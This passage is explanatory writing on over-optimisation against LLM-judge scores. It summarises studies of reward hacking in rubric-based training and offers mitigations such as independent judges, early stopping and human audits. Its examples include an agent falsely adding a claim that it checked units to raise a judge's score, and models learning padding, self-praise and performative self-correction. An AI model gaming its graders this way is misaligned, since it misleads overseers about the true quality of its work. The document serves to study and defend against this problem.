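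For a short pipeline with known final answers, it may be cheaper to skip step scores. Running all 81 HotpotQA pipelines cost Hua and colleagues $51.90. One of their search methods tested the better-performing pipelines on more questions and reached an average accuracy of 73.54% with a fifth of the tests, close to the best possible 74.27%. Huang and colleagues' SCOPE also tests whole pipelines one question at a time, and it drops a pipeline once the results show it is too inaccurate or too expensive. With 625 possible pipelines and few known answers, the builder can use step scores to narrow the field to two or three, then run those from start to finish alongside the current one.

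## What happens when agents are optimised against the scores

Picking the best of ten planners once inflates the winner's score, but scoring the winner again on fresh questions reveals the inflation. Repeatedly optimising an agent against the judge's score is a bigger problem, because the agent drifts toward whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where real quality stops rising.

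### Revision, search and training

An agent that revises its output after reading the judge's comments can raise its score without improving its answer. Suppose the judge comments that a reply about Harrow Foods doesn't mention checking the units. The agent can't open the filing, so it adds a sentence claiming that it checked them. The judge sees only the reply and raises the score from 6 to 8. This can happen in a single round because the comment tells the agent what to add. The harm is limited to that one reply, and the same comment would be useful to an agent that could reopen the filing.

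In a search over prompts or workflows, a program makes a change, runs the new version and keeps it if the judge's score goes up. If the judge favors long or confident replies, the search will keep prompts that happen to produce them. Each round also selects partly on noise in the scores, as a one-off choice does. A search's effects last longer than a revision's, because the builder then uses the winning version for every question. But a search can only find behavior that the existing model can produce under some prompt or workflow.

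Training on the score changes the model itself. In most of the experiments below, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely. A habit that raises the score slightly each time can spread to nearly every answer after a few hundred updates.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before LLM judges were common. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers to give each answer a score. Collecting human ratings throughout training was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. They could measure "true" quality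 at any time with the large model's scores.

True quality rose, peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

true quality = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

Quality is measured relative to the starting model, which is set at zero. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. That divergence is the average, over texts the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write each text than the starting model. The constant *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise.

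Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives a peak at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where quality is *b* times that distance. Take invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, and suppose the judge's score rises by one point per unit of distance. (In the experiments, its rise was only roughly linear.)

| Distance *d* | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
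| 8 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 16 | 16.0 | −1.75 |

At a distance of 12.2, all the real improvement is gone, although the judge's score is nearly three times its value at the peak. A better judge helps a lot. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, and reducing *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 here would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raise the real improvement there from 1.79 to 3.09.

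Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs that no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the normal range, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even after extra length has stopped helping. They also show that, under mild assumptions, random errors alone can't produce the fall. If the judge's score were true quality plus unrelated noise, optimization would waste some effort on the noise but still raise quality.

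They found a similar pattern when they chose the highest-scoring of *n* answers without changing the model. The formula becomes *d* (*a* − *b* *d*), with a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing from 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.2, and choosing from 60,000 gives only 3.2, so a small search applies fairly little optimisation pressure. These distances can't be compared with those from reinforcement learning, which moves the model much further for the same gain.

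*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's comparisons as a stand-in for true quality. All of this evidence is about whole answers rather than individual steps. The formula's constants also have to be measured for each set-up, so a builder can't use it to calculate in advance when to stop optimising.

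### Mimosa, a search guided by a judge

Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, tested a workflow search in which the judge had no part in the final grading. Mimosa builds a team of agents for a scientific computing task and then tries to improve it:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 designs a workflow, with a prompt and tools for each agent.
2. The agents do the task.
3. Claude Opus 4.5, now acting as the judge, reads the record of the run. It scores how well the run met the goal, how well the agents worked together, the quality of the output and how plausible the answer is. The overall score is the average of the four.
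4. The model reads this feedback and makes one change, such as rewriting a prompt, adding an agent or redirecting the output of one agent to another.
5. Mimosa keeps the new workflow only if its score is higher. It stops after ten rounds or once the score reaches 0.9.

The test was ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from published research. The benchmark's programs checked whether each task was solved, without using the judge's scores. The table shows success rates and the cost per task.

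| Model doing the work | Single agent | First workflow | Workflow after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2%, $0.05 | 32.4%, $0.38 | 43.1%, $1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8%, $0.56 | 18.6%, $1.00 | 21.6%, $3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8%, $1.46 | 31.3%, $2.20 | 30.3%, $7.80 |

The last two columns are the ones to compare, because some of the single agents' failures came from having to install their own software. The search solved 11 more tasks with DeepSeek, three more with GPT-4o and one fewer with Haiku. Each figure comes from a single run, so even the gain with DeepSeek may be partly luck.

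Under Mimosa's rule, the judge's score of the current best workflow can never fall. Averaged across the three models, the score rose in each of the first eight rounds. A builder without the benchmark's programs would therefore probably have seen the score rise with Haiku too, and paid more than three times as much per task for no actual improvement.

Legrand and colleagues didn't measure how closely the judge's scores tracked success on individual tasks, and they don't know whether using the same model to propose and judge changes makes the search reinforce its own preferences. They also acknowledge that the judge may reward an answer that is plausible but wrong. They describe the judge's accuracy as a matter of search efficiency, because the benchmark measures success independently. That is true of their experiment, but someone using Mimosa on a new problem has only the judge's score to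 go by.

Of these experiments, Mimosa also comes closest to having an agent revise its work after reading comments. But it revises the workflow and runs it again, so its results don't show what happens when an agent edits a finished answer to satisfy a judge.

### Training on rubric scores

The same rise and fall appeared in experiments from 2026 in which an LLM judge with a rubric supplied the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored each answer against a list of criteria, and that score was the reward. Every 20 updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions, but its grades did not affect the training.

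When the largest model was trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak, to about 46% at update 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit.

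Claude is stricter than GPT-4o mini, but a constant difference in strictness would lower the whole curve without making it turn down. Claude is only another model, and its own errors could have changed as the answers changed, so the researchers also looked at what the answers had turned into.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge with a strong one by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

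| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, therefore, the model mostly learned to get credit it hadn't earned. The judge made ordinary mistakes, accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for things the answer merely implied, or accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in about the same proportions.

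Results on HealthBench, an outside set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, support this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. This study and Yang and colleagues' both come from Scale AI and use the same weak judge and related training data, so they are not fully independent confirmations. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

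#### Which biases the model finds

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. Their judge gave a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, well-wishing phrases or praise of itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task, giving eight combinations of bias and task.

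The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exploitation began as early as update 68 and as late as update 478, so a short trial run can show no sign of it. Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training were exploited sooner, probably because the ordinary reward was already making them more common. The researchers suggest that the model didn't exploit the bias in the other two combinations because it hardly ever produced the feature, so it had little chance to be rewarded for it.

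They also trained the model with the same judge and no added bonus:

| Test | Before training | No added bias | With an exploited bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 to 27.3 |
| HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 to 44.4 |

Training on a judge's scores can therefore improve results on a benchmark, even when the judge is biased. Two of the three models that exploited a bias on health questions still scored slightly above the untrained model. But the improvement didn't extend to a general writing test, where the models trained without an added bias scored slightly lower than before.

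#### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A model can get worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

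On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model learned to include more, and as its answers grew longer, they contained more false claims.

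The same model did improve on HealthBench, but about three quarters of that benchmark's weight also rewards including things, so it has some of the same weakness. No people compared the answers, and the panel may be wrong about which were better overall. Still, anyone who plans to train on a rubric should first count how many of its criteria an agent could meet by writing more. The extractor's rubric is fairly safe because it checks whether one figure is right, while a rubric for the writer that lists ten things to mention would be much riskier.

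### Rewards for single steps

Scoring each step lets training reward the good parts of a failed run, but it also gives the agent more ways to raise its score without doing better work. Suppose a planner lists three useful searches, each scored 0.6, and then adds five trivial ones that the judge scores 1.0. The total rises from 1.8 to 6.8, although the extra searches find nothing new. Averaging the scores reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it, since the average still rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

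#### Step-wise rubric rewards

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, trained models to solve math problems in numbered steps. Checking only the final answer gives every step in a solution the same credit, but in 1,000 solutions they examined, a model judged 18.2% of steps in correct solutions to be wrong and 49.9% of steps in incorrect solutions to be right.

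Their method gives each step its own reward:

1. GPT-5 solves each problem several times. It then compares the correct and incorrect solutions and writes a short rubric with useful steps, common mistakes and, in some cases, especially good ideas.
2. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides which rubric items a new solution meets and names the step that each one belongs to.
3. A program adds up the credit for each step. The total available for each type of item is fixed.
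4. The program compares each step's credit with that of the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem.
5. Training adds this relative credit to a separate reward, which depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct.

The fixed totals make padding less worthwhile, since an extra step adds nothing to the score unless it meets another item. Without the comparison in stage 4, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model ended up writing each solution as a single step. An agent that decides where its own steps begin can change the unit being scored, but this isn't possible in a pipeline with fixed stages, where the log sets the boundaries.

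With the full method, accuracy improved on tests that compared final answers with known ones. The table shows the average over six math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

This is good evidence that a judge's step scores can improve a reward based on answers. It is weaker evidence about training on step scores alone, because every version with a rubric also had known answers.

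Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 rubric items from 100 training solutions. They agreed with it about whether the solution met the criterion on 89.3% of items (kappa 0.76). When both they and the judge assigned an item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. The judge repeated its choice of step 99.7% of the time when the researchers ran it ten times on each of ten solutions, so more runs wouldn't have resolved these disagreements. Training worked despite them, and the smaller model reached 71.0% even with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

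The same experiments show how a model can learn to look careful. On a hard set of competition problems, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model used an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution. The average rose to 25.4 after training on whole-solution rubric scores and 14.8 after training on step scores. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to the rubric, which can reward visible effort. But they don't report the count for a model trained on final answers alone, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. The rubric also didn't cause all the repetition. By their definition, 56.8% of the untrained model's solutions were already repetitive, compared with 48.1% after training on whole-solution scores and 26.5% after training on step scores.

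Training can reinforce a step in a wrong solution even when the two rewards are kept separate, so they go too far in arguing that this separation prevents a solution from gaining overall by exploiting the rubric. If four of eight attempts are correct, a correct answer is worth about +1 and a wrong one about −1 in the units that training uses, while the credit for one step can reach +2.6. The method is meant to reinforce sound steps in wrong solutions, but it can also reinforce unsound steps that the judge rates as sound.

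#### Good plans and failed tasks

An agent can also get good scores for its steps and do worse on the task. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find tools, plan how to use them and carry out the plan. They used three kinds of reward. The first two came from programs that checked the format of each step and compared the plan with a map of the dependencies between tools. The third combined the share of the expected tools that the agent found and used with a score for the final answer, usually given by an LLM judge.

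The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, gave separate verdicts on whether the answer did everything the user asked, whether the tool results supported its claims, and whether those results contained enough evidence. An answer got full credit only if it passed all three. On 100 runs with human labels, the judge's verdicts matched the labels 89%, 83% and 81% of the time, respectively.

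Yue and colleagues multiplied the plan reward by the answer score, limited to between 0 and 1, so that the agent received no reward for a neat plan if its answer failed. They then removed parts of the scheme one at a time. GPT-4.1 judged success on ToolBench, while a program scored API-Bank against known tool calls.

| Training | ToolBench success | API-Bank success |
|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 31.9% | 20% |
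| Full method | 49.7% | 24% |
| Plan reward not tied to the answer | 40.6% | 20% |
| No plan reward | 44.6% | 18% |
| No format reward | 44.2% | 14% |
| All rewards added together before scaling | 47.0% | 14% |

Rewarding plans whether or not the answer succeeded lowered the ToolBench score by 9 points. The score was also 4 points lower than with no plan reward, though chance could explain that difference. The last row shows a similar problem. When the researchers added the rewards together instead of scaling each one separately, the agent used more of the right tools on ToolBench but completed fewer tasks.

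The program's scores confirm part of the improvement. The accuracy of tool calls on API-Bank was 58.0%, compared with 43.5% after training on example runs only. Completed tasks rose from 20% to 24%, which is only two more tasks out of 50. The larger gain on ToolBench depends on GPT-4.1's judgments, though GPT-4.1 is a different model from the training judge.

### Catching the decline and limiting it

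#### A second judge outside the loop

The most direct way to notice that the scores have separated from actual quality is to use a second judge that never supplies rewards or comments. This judge can be an expensive model because it only has to grade a sample now and then. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but it graded only every 20th update.

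The second judge should come from a different model family. It should also grade some outputs without the rubric, since a judge that uses the same rubric can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. If the builder uses the second judge's scores to choose among many checkpoints, the chosen version needs a final test on fresh questions.

#### Stopping early and varying the rubric

Yang and colleagues also tested a change to the reward. At each update, a program leaves out a random selection of the criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

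| | Best checkpoint | Average over updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given better results than continuing to train with criteria left out, especially on science questions. A builder who can detect the peak should therefore stop there, and vary the rubric as an extra precaution. Near-duplicate criteria weaken that precaution, because one copy often remains when the other is left out. Yang and colleagues got better results when they left out similar criteria together.

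The training judge's score doesn't show when the panel's score peaks. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint. They propose a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then measures how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and a model that has fully absorbed a bad rubric would still score well.

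A common alternative is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. In the 2024 study of preference training, correcting for length, a known bias, didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

#### Checks in code and known outcomes

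A confident explanation can't change the result of a program that compares the extractor's figure with the cited page. For the accounts pipeline, the builder could give a step no reward if its output fails such a check, whatever the judge's score. Code checks can still be too narrow. Yue and colleagues' format checks helped, but a correctly formatted tool call can be the wrong one to make.

When final answers are known, the builder can make the step rewards depend on them, as Yue and colleagues did with their answer score. For example, the accounts pipeline could train partly on questions about companies that publish their own interest cover. A faulty step can still earn a reward when the final answer happens to be right, so this works best alongside a check of the step itself.

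#### Regular human audits

None of these experiments tested regular human audits during training, but the arithmetic is the same as for calibration. Suppose an accountant rates 100 random outputs before training and another 100 after 200 updates. The judge's average rises from 7.4 to 8.6, while the equivalent average from the accountant's ratings rises from 6.5 to 7.1, so only half of the judge's 1.2-point gain is real. The gap between the two averages has grown by 0.6 points. If the differences between the judge's scores and the accountant's have a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error of that growth is 0.2, which makes the growth too large to attribute to chance.

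The accountant should rate old and new outputs mixed together, without knowing which are which. Each audit needs a fresh sample of new outputs. For revision and search, the builder can audit the first and last versions.

The audits can also help repair the judge. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of training a new reward model on fresh human ratings several times during optimisation. Using a new model for each of *k* equal stages would raise true quality by *b* × *d* × log *k* compared with using one model throughout. In the invented example, training to a distance of 8 against one judge gives a quality of 1.35, while four stages of 2 each would give 5.8. The calculation assumes that every new judge is as good as the first was at the start and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. With an LLM judge, the equivalent would be to rewrite the rubric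 or replace the model whenever an audit finds that the gap has grown.
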